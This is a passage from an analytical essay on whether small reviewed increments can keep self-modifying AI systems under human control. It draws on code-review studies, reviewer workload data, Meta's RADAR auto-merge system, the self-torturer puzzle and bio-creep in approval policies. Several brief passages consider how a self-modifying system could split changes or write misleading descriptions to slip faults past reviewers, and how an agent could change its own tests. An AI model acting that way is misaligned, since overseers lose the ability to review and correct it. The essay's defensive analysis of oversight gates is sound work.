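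Teams also hope that small changes will be merged faster. Kudrjavets and colleagues tested this on 845,316 pull requests from 100 projects in ten programming languages. The correlation between the number of lines changed and the time to merge was 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They concluded that small changes do not merge faster. Larger changes did have a slight tendency to take longer, but it was too weak to be much use for planning.

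Speed is a poor measure of review quality, because a reviewer can approve a change quickly without reading it. The study is more relevant to the delay that small steps can add. If a 20-line change waits almost as long for approval as a 200-line one, splitting the work into smaller changes may multiply the total wait.

### What reviewers need, and what they find

Programmers have little doubt that small changes are easier to review. For *What Makes a Code Change Easier to Review* (2018), Ram, Sawant and colleagues interviewed ten professional developers and collected ratings of 98 real changes from 35 reviewers. The interviewees focused on a change's size, its description, and whether its commit history (the record of intermediate edits) was easy to follow. Their rule of thumb was a maximum of about 250 lines. One objected that some jobs need a lot of code, and preferred to measure a change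 by how much functionality it adds.

Nine of the ten stressed that the description should explain why the author wants the change. This fits a 2013 study of Microsoft by Bacchelli and Bird, which di Biase and colleagues cite as finding that understanding a change is among the hardest parts of reviewing it. A diff doesn't show what the author was trying to do, and a reviewer who doesn't know the aim can't tell whether the code achieves it.

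The developers in these interviews were judging how easy a review is, not how much it catches. Rahman and colleagues cite work by Siy and colleagues in which 75% of the defects found in code review would have made the program harder to develop later but didn't stop it from working. Finding such defects is valuable to a software team, but a gate on a self-modifying system exists mainly to stop harmful behaviour. Most of the findings in a count like the Cisco study's may be unrelated to that.

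Working in small steps is clearly practical for people. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues studied code review at Google in 2018. Kudrjavets and colleagues cite its findings that the median change was 24 lines and that more than 10% of changes altered a single line. In their own data, half of the pull requests had 22 lines or fewer. They say they can't tell whether programmers were following advice to keep changes small or whether most edits, such as bug fixes, are naturally short.

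### Splitting by purpose and splitting by length

The experiment by di Biase and colleagues tested splitting changes by purpose, with the refactor in one pull request and the new behaviour in another. SmartBear's rule limits length, so a programmer could follow it by cutting a 2,000-line feature every 400 lines. The experiment's evidence would not apply to those pieces.

Most practical guidance mixes advice about the size of a change with advice about keeping it to a single purpose. Linux developers ask for logically independent changes, each of which leaves the system working, according to Ram and colleagues. All ten of their interviewees disliked pull requests that dealt with several issues at once, and one said that a change with a single purpose is easier to roll back. Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, advises keeping changes under 500 lines but allows for judgement.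 For example, 200 lines of working code with 600 lines of repetitive tests might be fine.

Splitting a change by length alone can give a reviewer a piece that makes little sense by itself. If one piece adds a function that no other code calls yet, the reviewer can check that the function runs but not that it suits its purpose, because the code that uses it comes in a later piece.

Dividing a change by purpose, even sensibly, still hides some faults. Suppose one increment adds a function `set_timeout(seconds)` to an agent's harness to limit how long a tool may run. A later increment calls `set_timeout(5000)` because its author was thinking in milliseconds. A tool that should have stopped after 5 seconds can now run for 83 minutes. Each increment does one thing and looks fine on its own, since the second diff contains only the call and 5,000 is an ordinary number of milliseconds. A reviewer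 would be more likely to notice the mistake if they saw both increments together or looked up the function.

Reviewers sometimes look beyond the diff. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) analysed 92,042 review comments on pull requests written by AI agents and found that 6.5% named an existing part of the program outside the change. The true share is probably higher, since the matching method missed many references. The odds of such a comment rose by 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the program, although the trend was uncertain among the largest programs. The number of lines in a diff therefore understates the work of reviewing it. A one-line change to a large program may require an hour of reading elsewhere in the code, and a limit on diff size does nothing to make the reviewer do it.

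### AI reviewers and the size of a change

AI reviewers don't get tired in the way people do, so they might be expected to handle large diffs better. Anthropic has published some figures by size. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a tool in which several AI agents look for bugs in parallel, check each other's findings and rank them by severity. A person still decides whether to approve the change. On Anthropic's own pull requests, the results were as follows:

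| Size of pull request | Share with at least one finding | Average number of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 lines | 31% | 0.5 |
| Over 1,000 lines | 84% | 7.5 |

The tool reports more problems in large changes than in small ones, but fewer per line, as at Cisco. Small changes produced more than 10 findings per 1,000 lines and large ones fewer than 7.5. The same objections apply, because the large changes may have contained fewer bugs per line. The tool also assigns more agents to large or complex changes, so the two groups did not get the same review.

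Anthropic adds that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That figure measures false alarms and doesn't show how many bugs the tool missed in changes of either size.

To measure misses, researchers need changes with a known set of faults. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) scores AI reviewers against a list of the real issues in each pull request, supplied by people or other sources. A reviewer's recall is the fraction of those issues it finds. Measuring recall on the same pull requests, first whole and then divided, would test premise 2 for AI reviewers much more directly than counting findings.

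One of Anthropic's examples counts against premise 2 for human reviewers. A one-line change to a live service looked routine, and a colleague would normally have approved it quickly. The tool flagged it as critical because it would have broken authentication, which controls who can access the service. The engineer later said they would not have caught the problem alone. The change's small size was probably part of the reason it looked safe.

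In another case, the tool was reviewing a change to encryption code when it found that an older bug in adjacent code had been silently wiping a store of encryption keys. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the tool's manual, explains that its agents examine each change in the context of the whole program. An AI reviewer with that access is less exposed to the timeout problem than a person who reads only the diff, though it still can't see increments the author hasn't proposed yet.

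### From human authors to systems that edit themselves

This evidence modestly supports premise 2. Reviewers give less attention to each part of a large change, and dividing a change by purpose seems to help them understand it. But nobody has found a size below which reviewers reliably catch important problems, and in the experiment that comes closest to testing the premise, dividing the change did not increase the number of real faults found.

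Nearly all the human studies concern ordinary programmers making honest mistakes. The results should carry over best when a self-modifying system edits its own harness code, makes accidental errors and submits the change to a human, because the reviewer's task is then much the same. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* found a similar link between program size and outside references in pull requests written by humans. The results should carry over less well to an author who wants to get a fault through review, because that author can choose how to split up the change.

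Descriptions are a weaker point because reviewers rely on them heavily to understand a change, and a language model can write a clear, confident description that doesn't match what the diff does. Only one interviewee in Ram and colleagues' study distrusted descriptions, explaining that "the code cannot lie and users do lie". A gate could have reviewers write down what a diff does before they read the system's description of it. That would take longer and lose some of the benefit of small, well-described changes.

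The evidence also covers only some of what these systems change. None of these studies tested whether reviewers judge ten short edits to a prompt or stored skill better than one long edit. The premise that smaller changes get better reviews means almost nothing for weights, because a reviewer can't read a weight diff of any size.

A laboratory can test how well its own gate performs. It could take changes that its system proposed, plant known faults in them, and give some reviewers the whole change and others the pieces. If some of the faults appeared only when two pieces were combined, the test would also show what reviewers miss when they see one piece at a time. Twenty-eight participants were too few to establish whether smaller changes get better reviews in a small Java game, but a company whose agents submit thousands of pull requests could run a much larger test.

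## How many changes reviewers can handle

Premise 3 is that reviewers can keep up with the increments a system proposes. An example with invented numbers shows how they can fall behind. Suppose ten reviewers each read 300 lines an hour for two hours a day, or 6,000 lines a day in total. If their company produces 5,000 lines a day, they have time to spare. If output rises eightfold to 40,000 lines, 34,000 lines go unread every day. After 20 working days the backlog is 680,000 lines, which the reviewers would need about 113 more working days to read even if nobody wrote anything new.

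Smaller steps add to the load, because a reviewer has to find out what each change is for before judging it. If this orientation takes $c$ minutes per change and a reviewer reads $v$ lines a minute, then reviewing $L$ lines split into $n$ changes takes

$$T = \frac{L}{v} + nc$$

If reviewers read 300 lines an hour and need ten minutes to orient themselves to each change, 400 lines take 90 minutes to review as one change and 180 minutes as ten 40-line changes. The ten reviewers could handle about 5,300 lines a day in 400-line changes, but only about 2,700 in 40-line changes.

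The real penalty may be smaller. In the experiment by di Biase and colleagues, people who reviewed both parts of a split change in one sitting took no longer than people who reviewed the change whole. The penalty should be larger when the parts arrive days apart or go to different reviewers.

Delays also start well before reviewers run out of time. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where changes arrive at random, the average time from submission to approval is $1/(\mu - \lambda)$ days, where $\mu$ is the number of changes reviewers can finish per day and $\lambda$ is the number that arrive per day. If reviewers can finish ten changes a day, the average is half a day when eight arrive, one day when nine arrive and two days when 9.5 arrive. A team that wants quick reviews therefore needs spare capacity.

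### What happened when agents began writing the code

An eightfold rise in output is plausible. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Claude's share of that code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to above 80% by May 2026. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity, not quality. Line count is a better measure of the load on reviewers, since useless lines take as long to read as useful ones.

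An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change at Anthropic before it can merge. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third. That is a substantial gain, because those bugs had got past every check in place at the time, but about two-thirds would still have got through. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

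Meta has already reached that point. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of diffs per developer rose 51% in a year, with AI agents accounting for more than 80% of the increase. The diffs that people merged also grew by 105.9% in lines of code. Multiplying the two increases gives roughly three times as many lines per developer. Over the same year, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting for review.

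Diffs at Meta therefore became larger as agents wrote more of the code, which is the opposite of the small-step proposal. If diffs had stayed the same length, each developer would have produced about three times as many as the year before, instead of one and a half times as many. Reviewers who were already falling behind would have had about twice as many changes to understand as they actually did.

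Anthropic and Meta are unusual companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers a broader sample, using records from an analytics service that tracks engineering work, including code, task lists and calendars. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the paper compares firms that had just adopted them with firms that had not yet done so, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. In the August 2026 version, which covers 718 firms, those that adopted coding agents added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. The increase in finished work was too small to distinguish from zero, and the estimate ruled out a rise of more than 12%.

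A November version follows 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives its main results:

| After a firm adopts coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks (borderline significance) | +13.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |

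The first two rows imply that the average pull request grew by only about 6%, but the time from starting a review to finishing it rose by 58.5%. Firms also moved people towards reviewing. Review labour rose by an estimated 43.4%, while coding labour fell by 22.7%. The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

Woodruff had written two days earlier that most overloaded teams start approving changes without reading them. After seeing the new figures, he concluded that the typical firm instead puts more effort into reading them, and he now says review works as a safeguard under heavy load. He cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that the number of bug reports doesn't show how many serious failures occurred.

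Hiring more reviewers is not an easy way to increase how many changes can be reviewed. People already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and a new employee takes time to learn it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also find that human work later in the process limits what AI coding can deliver. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that one cannot easily replace the other. In a standard economic model that gives the two equal weight (an assumption made here for illustration), doubling AI effort while holding human effort fixed would raise output by 21%, and unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The number of new apps in four large app marketplaces rose moderately, but total app use did not.

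These studies are the best evidence that human review can slow a system down. Agents produced far more code, but reviewers took longer over each change, and the amount of finished work rose much less. Some of that gap is probably code that was never going to be useful. Either way, the slowdown came from requiring a person's approval, which works whatever the size of each change.

### Approval fatigue

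Reviewers' own accounts are less encouraging. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and then analysed 2,590 survey responses from the same company. Asked how things had changed since AI began writing code, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% that it had become easier. Among other comparisons with the time before AI:

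| | Yes or more often | No or less often |
|---|---|---|
| Changes are too large | 60% | 13% |
| My review is less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Code is subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| Review leaves me more mentally drained | 56% | 24% |
| I have less patience and focus for review | 53% | 19% |

One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another said many people rubber-stamp changes.

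These answers are self-reports from one company, and only 9% of the people invited took part. They don't necessarily conflict with Chen and Stratton's figures, because a reviewer can spend longer on a change and still review it less thoroughly than they wanted if the code is harder to understand. Nearly half of the respondents said that authors were now more often unable to explain their own changes. Interviewees also said they used to read a trusted colleague's code less closely, but could no longer rely on this because they couldn't tell how much of it the colleague had looked at.

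It is also unclear how far AI agents cause shallower reviews. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after the projects started using agents. The developers' reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in projects without agents, which suggests some wider change in how people develop software.

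Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests after a long run of harmless ones. Small increments make it more likely. Suppose a reviewer sees 50 increments a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. They will see a harmful one about once every 20 working days, and if they approve everything without looking, they will be right 99.9% of the time. An agent that asks for permission before every command can send its user many such requests an hour.

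A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are inattentive, though. In this example a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of increments, and a week of records wouldn't be enough to distinguish that reviewer from one who approved everything without reading it. Planted faults would reveal the difference. If one in every 50 increments contained a planted fault, each reviewer would have about one a day to find.

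AI assistance has not removed the strain so far. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents had used AI to help with reviews. Most of those asked said that it had improved the quality (78%) and speed (68%) of their reviews. But people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. More than half said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried that often that they had relied on AI too much. Respondents had found helpful ways to deal with the other main problems of AI review, such as inaccurate or long-winded comments, but not with overreliance.

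In the same survey, only 18% of respondents had used or seen a rule that blocked pull requests above a certain size or complexity, and 11% ranked it among the two most helpful measures. Since respondents were choosing among measures they knew, this suggests more than half of those with experience of such a rule ranked it in their top two. The most popular measure, which 27% chose, was to have authors review their own changes before asking anyone else to.

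### RADAR, Meta's system for skipping human review

Meta's answer to its backlog was to stop asking people to review changes that looked safe. Its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), decides which diffs can merge without a person reading them. For most diffs that an AI agent has written, Adams and colleagues describe a process with these steps:

1. **Eligibility rules.** The agent works from a runbook, a standing set of instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. The runbook needs a clean record over the previous 60 days, with no production incidents (failures in live services), few reverts (merged changes that someone later undid) and few rejections by human reviewers. Some code is off limits, including open-source projects and code subject to financial reporting law.

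2. **Risk score.** A machine-learning model estimates how likely the diff is to cause a production incident. Runbooks with a strong record can merge diffs from the safest 50% by this score, and other AI sources only from the safest 20%.

3. **AI review.** A language model reads the diff and sorts each change into safe types, such as added tests or corrected comments, and risky ones, such as logic errors or security holes. It must find only safe types and rate its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.

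4. **Fixed checks.** Ordinary programs, which give the same answer every time, validate the diff before it merges.

5. **Daily caps.** Each runbook has a limit on how many diffs RADAR will merge per day. The limits range from 10 to 2,000.

A diff that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer. If it passes every stage, a person can still reject it during a set waiting period.

Meta has different rules for diffs from other sources. Some programs make the same fully specified edit throughout the code, such as replacing an outdated command. Meta reviews such a program once and then accepts all its diffs without AI review. This is a sound way to save reviewers' time, because a person who understands the rule knows what every diff will do. The default is stricter for diffs written by people, and only the safest 5% by risk score qualify.

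RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs, at a peak of about 25,000 a day, and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that its diffs had one-third the revert rate of other diffs and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents. They also say that RADAR cut the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", which can't be literally true because a duration can't fall by more than 100%. The reported 35% fall in median review time is easier to interpret.

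RADAR's lower incident rate doesn't show that it reviews code better than people do, because it selects the diffs least likely to cause trouble and leaves the rest to people. Suppose that half of a company's diffs are simple and cause one incident in every 50,000, while the other half are complicated and cause one in every 1,000. A gate that approved the simple half without any review would have one-fiftieth the incident rate of the human reviewers. The published ratio could therefore come from the selection alone, even if the AI review adds nothing.

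A fair test would take diffs that RADAR is ready to approve and randomly assign each one to RADAR or a human reviewer. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign diffs at random and that other differences could explain the results. They also report that experts examined all the incidents, and the experts apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, skipping human review did little harm in those cases, though reviewers also catch problems that never become incidents.

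The record shows that a company can merge hundreds of thousands of selected changes this way without an obvious rise in failures. It is weaker evidence about self-modification, because RADAR's risk score predicts failures in Meta's live services, and an edit that slowly made a model more deceptive would probably not cause one. Most of the types of change that RADAR's AI reviewer treats as safe, such as formatting and unused code, are also unlike a new system prompt or a different reward for training. RADAR also blocks runbooks with words such as "test" in their names so that agents can't change the tests without a person's oversight, and that rule would transfer well to self-modification.

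Meta has also loosened the system over time. It raised the share of diffs that could pass the risk score from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, and saw no decline in safety. One organisation within Meta has relaxed the threshold for AI-written diffs so far that the score effectively no longer filters them. Each step may have been reasonable, but Meta loosened the standard for skipping human review while the backlog was putting pressure on it to do so.

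### Does a step limit slow change?

The small-step proposal needs to cap both the size of each increment and the number accepted per day. If a gate accepts increments of up to 100 lines and a single runbook merges 2,000 increments a day, the highest cap at Meta, that runbook can change 200,000 lines a day. The ten reviewers in the opening example would need more than six weeks to read one day's changes.

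RADAR's caps limit the number of changes accepted, but they apply to each runbook separately, so the total grows with the number of runbooks. Their stated purpose is to keep any one source from flooding the queue of changes waiting to merge. A cap meant to keep people in control would have to cover all sources together and depend on how much people can read. The waiting period before a merge is also little help to reviewers at full volume, because someone who glanced at each of 2,000 diffs for one minute would need 33 hours.

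A size limit by itself therefore doesn't slow change. It increases the number of reviews, which adds to the pressure to automate them. Whether change slows depends on whether the work waits for a person or goes to automated review when human reviewers are at capacity. At the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, most of the work waited for a person, and delivery slowed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a software company with several hundred engineers, where managers told staff to double their output with AI. According to Newman and colleagues, it found that the review load rose in step with output and that AI review largely replaced human review.

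More companies will probably follow the second course, because waiting for review limits how much software they can produce. Woodruff reports a simulation by Chen and Stratton in which software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey in which 45% of engineers and managers called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations already have agents review code that those agents wrote. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in respondents naming review as the bottleneck.

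Premise 3 is most plausible when a system tries many changes and keeps few. Only 20 of autoresearch's 700 experiments produced improvements. If each short edit takes ten minutes of orientation and a few more minutes to read, one person could review all 20 in an afternoon. The loop could run overnight on a copy of the program without stopping for each decision, and a person could decide in the morning which edits to apply to the real one. The premise is already false for a company that merges thousands of AI-written changes a day, unless most of the reviewers are machines.

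## Why acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable total

A reviewer could read every increment, judge each one correctly, and still approve a system they would have refused as a whole. This possibility contradicts Premise 4, which is that acceptable steps add up to an acceptable total. Philosophers and medical statisticians have both studied cases where the total is bad although nobody intends harm.

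### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may move it up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move it back down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, but he has tried the device and knows that the highest settings are excruciating. At the top he would have $10 million, and he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

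The puzzle needs three premises:

1. The man prefers more money to less, and less pain to more.
2. Neighbouring settings feel the same to him, so at every setting he would rather move up one and take the money.
3. He would rather be at 0 with nothing than at 1,000 with $10 million.

Each premise sounds reasonable, but together they make his preferences circular. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences are therefore not transitive. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C.

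Under the standard theory of rational choice, which requires transitive preferences, the man is irrational. But Tenenbaum and Raffman point out in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that his preferences seem quite ordinary. Quinn thought most people were in a similar position. He observes, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), that one more bite of food won't make anyone look fatter, but very many bites will.

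Reviewers of a self-modifying system can face the same choice. Each increment brings a visible gain, such as a faster program, and a loss too small to notice. Once they approve it, the next increment starts from the new version.

### Three replies to the puzzle

Quinn's answer was that the man should choose a stopping point in advance and stick to it. For a review gate, this would mean writing down a limit, such as "accuracy must never fall below 88%", before the first increment arrives.

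Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the stopping point is arbitrary. Suppose the man plans to stop at setting 25 but goes on to 26 and stops there. He has more money and feels no worse than he had planned to, so it is hard to say what he did wrong. The philosopher Michael Bratman had defended keeping to a plan by arguing that someone who abandons one stopping point has little reason to expect to keep to another. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person knows the top setting is unacceptable and can stop before reaching it.

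They may be right about one clear-headed person, but Bratman's worry applies better to an organisation. The people who approve the next exception may not be those who set the limit, and may be under more pressure. Meta, for example, gradually loosened RADAR's risk threshold while it had a backlog of reviews.

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005) dispute the second premise instead in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*. If setting 0 is painless and every setting feels exactly like the one before it, setting 1,000 must be painless too, which contradicts the story. At least one step must therefore change how the man feels. He could find such steps by recording his sensations many times at each setting. In their example, he feels no discomfort 82% of the time at setting 10 and 81% of the time at setting 11.

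By a standard formula, he would need about 24,000 readings at each setting to distinguish 82% from 81% reliably, but only about 270 to distinguish 82% from 72%. Likewise, a gate could detect a large accumulated change with far less testing than it would need to detect any one of the small changes behind it.

Better measurement doesn't help if the man notices each small increase in pain and still thinks it is worth $10,000. Voorhoeve and Binmore trace this version of the puzzle to a common mental shortcut. When two options are similar in one respect, people tend to ignore that respect and decide on the others. The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in experiments that this habit can lead people into loops. A software reviewer could fall into one with these three versions:

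| Version | Accuracy | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 seconds |
| B | 89% | 8 seconds |
| C | 88% | 6 seconds |

Suppose a reviewer ignores differences in accuracy of one point or less, but otherwise cares most about accuracy. They replace version A with version B because B is faster, and later replace B with version C for the same reason. Given a choice between A and C, they would have kept A, because C is more than one point less accurate.

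Voorhoeve and Binmore's remedy is to value every setting against one distant baseline. The man asks how much money he would need at setting 0 to be as well off as at setting 11 with its $110,000. If the answer is $60,000, setting 11 is worth $60,000 more to him than setting 0. If he would pay $50,000 to avoid setting 749, that setting is worth $50,000 less to him than setting 0. Once every setting has a dollar value, his preferences can't form a loop. The method doesn't work for settings close to the baseline, because he would be tempted to ignore the small differences again. He needs another baseline, further away, for those settings.

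Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that careful measurement can solve every case. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer. Then the choice to smoke one more is the same every time, so there is no point at which the right choice changes. Under standard theory, a person with fixed preferences should smoke either every cigarette or none, although smoking a few and then quitting seems rational.

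"Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" compares the self-torturer to someone writing a book. No single afternoon of work is essential, but a writer who takes every afternoon off will never finish. A pattern of choices can therefore be irrational even if no single choice in it is. On this view, the self-torturer's aim of living without severe pain requires him to stop at an acceptable setting, but it doesn't determine which one.

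Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets the earlier steps and has no reason to expect more of them. It seems rational for him to take the money every time, even though he ends up in agony. A gate that shows reviewers only the latest diff puts them in much the same position. An AI reviewer with no memory or record of earlier increments is even closer to his situation.

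Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution fails to escape the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, considers both their solution and the plan-based answer incomplete.

Applied to review gates, Voorhoeve and Binmore's argument suggests that a bad series must contain at least one step that a sensitive enough test could detect. Tenenbaum and Raffman's argument suggests instead that reviewers could judge every increment perfectly and still fail, unless someone also judges the series as a whole. In practice, most gates have a simpler problem, because they allow steps that are known to make the system slightly worse.

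### Why "no worse than" doesn't carry over

Tests of software and medicines are never exact. A gate that rejected every version with a slightly lower score would turn away many harmless increments through bad luck. Statisticians therefore often use a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss at which a new version still counts as no worse than the reference version. With a margin of $\delta$, a new version $P'$ passes against a reference version $P$ if

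$$m(P') \ge m(P) - \delta$$

where $m$ is the score and higher is better. This relation is not transitive unless $\delta$ is zero. With a margin of one percentage point, a version that scores 89% passes against one that scores 90%, and 88% passes against 89%, but 88% fails against 90%.

If the gate always compares a proposal with the last accepted version, the only guarantee after $n$ approvals is

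$$m(P_n) \ge m(P_0) - n\delta$$

If a rule allows each change to lower accuracy by one percentage point, ten approved changes can take it from 90% to 80%. Approving every step doesn't ensure that the final version is acceptable, because the test establishes only that each version is close to the one before. If a team regards 85% as the lowest acceptable accuracy, a step from 85.5% to 84.5% passes the test but falls below the team's limit.

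Allowing a smaller loss at each step would limit the total loss, but it would require many more test questions. To limit the total loss over ten steps to one point, the gate would have to limit each step to a tenth of a point. By the usual formula, if the old and new versions are both 90% accurate, a gate needs about 11,000 test questions per version for a good chance of confirming that the new one is within one point of the old one. The number of questions rises with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin of a tenth of a point would take about 1.1 million per version.

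Comparing each new version with the original takes far fewer test questions. A one-point margin against the original needs only 11,000 questions, and it limits the total loss to one point however many steps the system takes, as long as the test results are right.

A gate can also require each change to improve the measured score, as autoresearch does. That score can then fall only through test error. But this rule doesn't protect qualities the score leaves out, and most systems have several qualities worth protecting.

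### Bio-creep in medical software

Medical statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep. If a second drug is slightly worse than the first but within the margin, and a third is slightly worse than the second, the standard of treatment can slip with each successful trial.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same risk, bio-creep, in software that helps doctors make diagnoses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed letting manufacturers update such software under rules agreed in advance, without a fresh review each time, but didn't specify how to decide which updates to accept. Feng and colleagues expected bio-creep to be a greater danger for software than for drugs because a company can produce new versions of software quickly and easily.

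They began by defining an acceptable update when more than one measure matters. Most of their examples use two. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom the software correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software correctly clears. An update from model $f$ to model $f'$ is acceptable if

$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f) - \epsilon_k \text{ for every measure } k$$

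and $f'$ is also better than $f$ on at least one measure. Here $m_k$ is the score on measure $k$ and $\epsilon_k$ is the margin for that measure. Feng and colleagues represent the rule as an acceptability graph, in which each model is a point and an arrow from one model to another marks an acceptable update.

A path of arrows can lead to a model that is worse in every way. Suppose the margin is five percentage points and the software starts at 80% on both measures:

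| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 80% |
| Second | 77.5% | 81.25% |
| Third | 78.75% | 78.75% |

The update from the first version to the second is acceptable because sensitivity falls by only 2.5 points and specificity rises. The update from the second to the third is also acceptable because specificity falls only slightly and sensitivity rises. But updating directly from the first version to the third would not be acceptable, because the third is worse than the first on both measures.

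Tracking more behaviours can make the decline faster. If a gate tracks eight kinds of behaviour, as EMERGE does, with a margin of one point on each, an update could make seven of them one point worse and the eighth a tenth of a point better. If a different behaviour improves each time, eight such updates would leave every behaviour almost seven points worse, even though each update passed the gate.

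### First version, latest version or every version

Feng and colleagues compared several approval policies, which differ mainly in the reference version they use. One tests each proposal against the first version, and another tests it against the latest approved version. A stricter policy requires each proposal to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. The comparison also included a policy of never updating and one of accepting every proposal.

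Each policy was scored by its bad approval count, which is the expected number of bad approvals in a recent window of time. An approval is bad if the new version is an unacceptable update to any earlier approved version, even if it looks acceptable compared with the latest one. The third version in the example above would therefore count as a bad approval. The policy that tests against every approved version also limits the bad approval count across the whole window, which makes it a simple form of error budget.

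That policy tests a proposal against the oldest approved version first, then the next oldest, and stops at the first failure. If every test is right, no measure can fall more than the margin below the best score any approved version has reached on it, however many updates are made.

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times, with a margin of five percentage points and windows of 15 time steps. In one simulation, the manufacturer's proposals got steadily worse over 200 steps by the alternating method in the example. In another, which lasted 100 steps, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then declined and improved in turn. These are the averages:

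| Reference version | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Steady decline: bad approvals | Ups and downs: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (never update) | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% | 0 |
| First version | 77.9% | 0.06 | 74.9% | 6.30 |
| Latest approved version | 71.5% | 1.18 | 80.1% | 0.02 |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% | 0 |

The figures for bad approvals are the highest in any window. Specificity followed almost the same pattern as sensitivity.

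In the simulation of steady decline, testing against the latest version let sensitivity fall by about seven points, more than the margin was supposed to allow. The fall took an average of only nine updates. In the other simulation, the same policy did slightly better than any other.

The policy that tested against the first version had the opposite weakness. It stopped the steady decline, but once the software had improved, a version could be much worse than the one before it and still compare well with the original. In the simulation with ups and downs, the policy approved an average of 43 versions, and much of the early improvement was gone by the end. Only the policy of testing against every approved version did well in both simulations.

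These were simulations, and Feng and colleagues designed the steady decline to provoke bio-creep. Real manufacturers don't usually submit a long series of carefully balanced bad updates. The results show that a reasonable-looking rule can allow a serious decline, but not how often this happens in practice.

### What each choice costs

The main drawback of testing against every approved version, the safest policy, is that patients would wait longer for better software. In a simulation where each proposal was four points better than the current version on both measures, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% under this policy. It was 77.1% when the policy tested against the latest version and 77.9% when it tested against the first. Accepting everything gave 79.0%, but only because every proposal happened to be good.

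Comparing each increment with the latest version is easiest for a human reviewer because it produces the shortest diff. Reviewers could read that diff while an automated test compares the system's behaviour with older versions, so that nobody has to reread a year's worth of changes for every increment.

Running hundreds of old versions on fresh test data would be expensive, so a gate could keep only the first version and whichever version scored best on each measure. This would protect most of the gains, but the highest of many scores is often partly luck, so the resulting limits would be a little too strict.

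Testing against every approved version can also prevent changes that people want. Suppose a hospital decides that its software raises too many false alarms, and would accept a ten-point loss of sensitivity to reduce them. A permanent five-point margin rules out that change, whether the loss comes in one step or in ten. Someone needs the authority to set a new reference version, and should treat that as a major decision, because later tests will no longer count what the system has already lost.

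Old versions can also become poor benchmarks when conditions change. Feng and colleagues tested a setting where the better of two versions kept changing. Even testing against every approved version then let bad updates through, and average specificity fell to 68.7%, compared with 71.1% for software that never changed. A self-modifying agent whose users and tasks keep changing could have the same problem.

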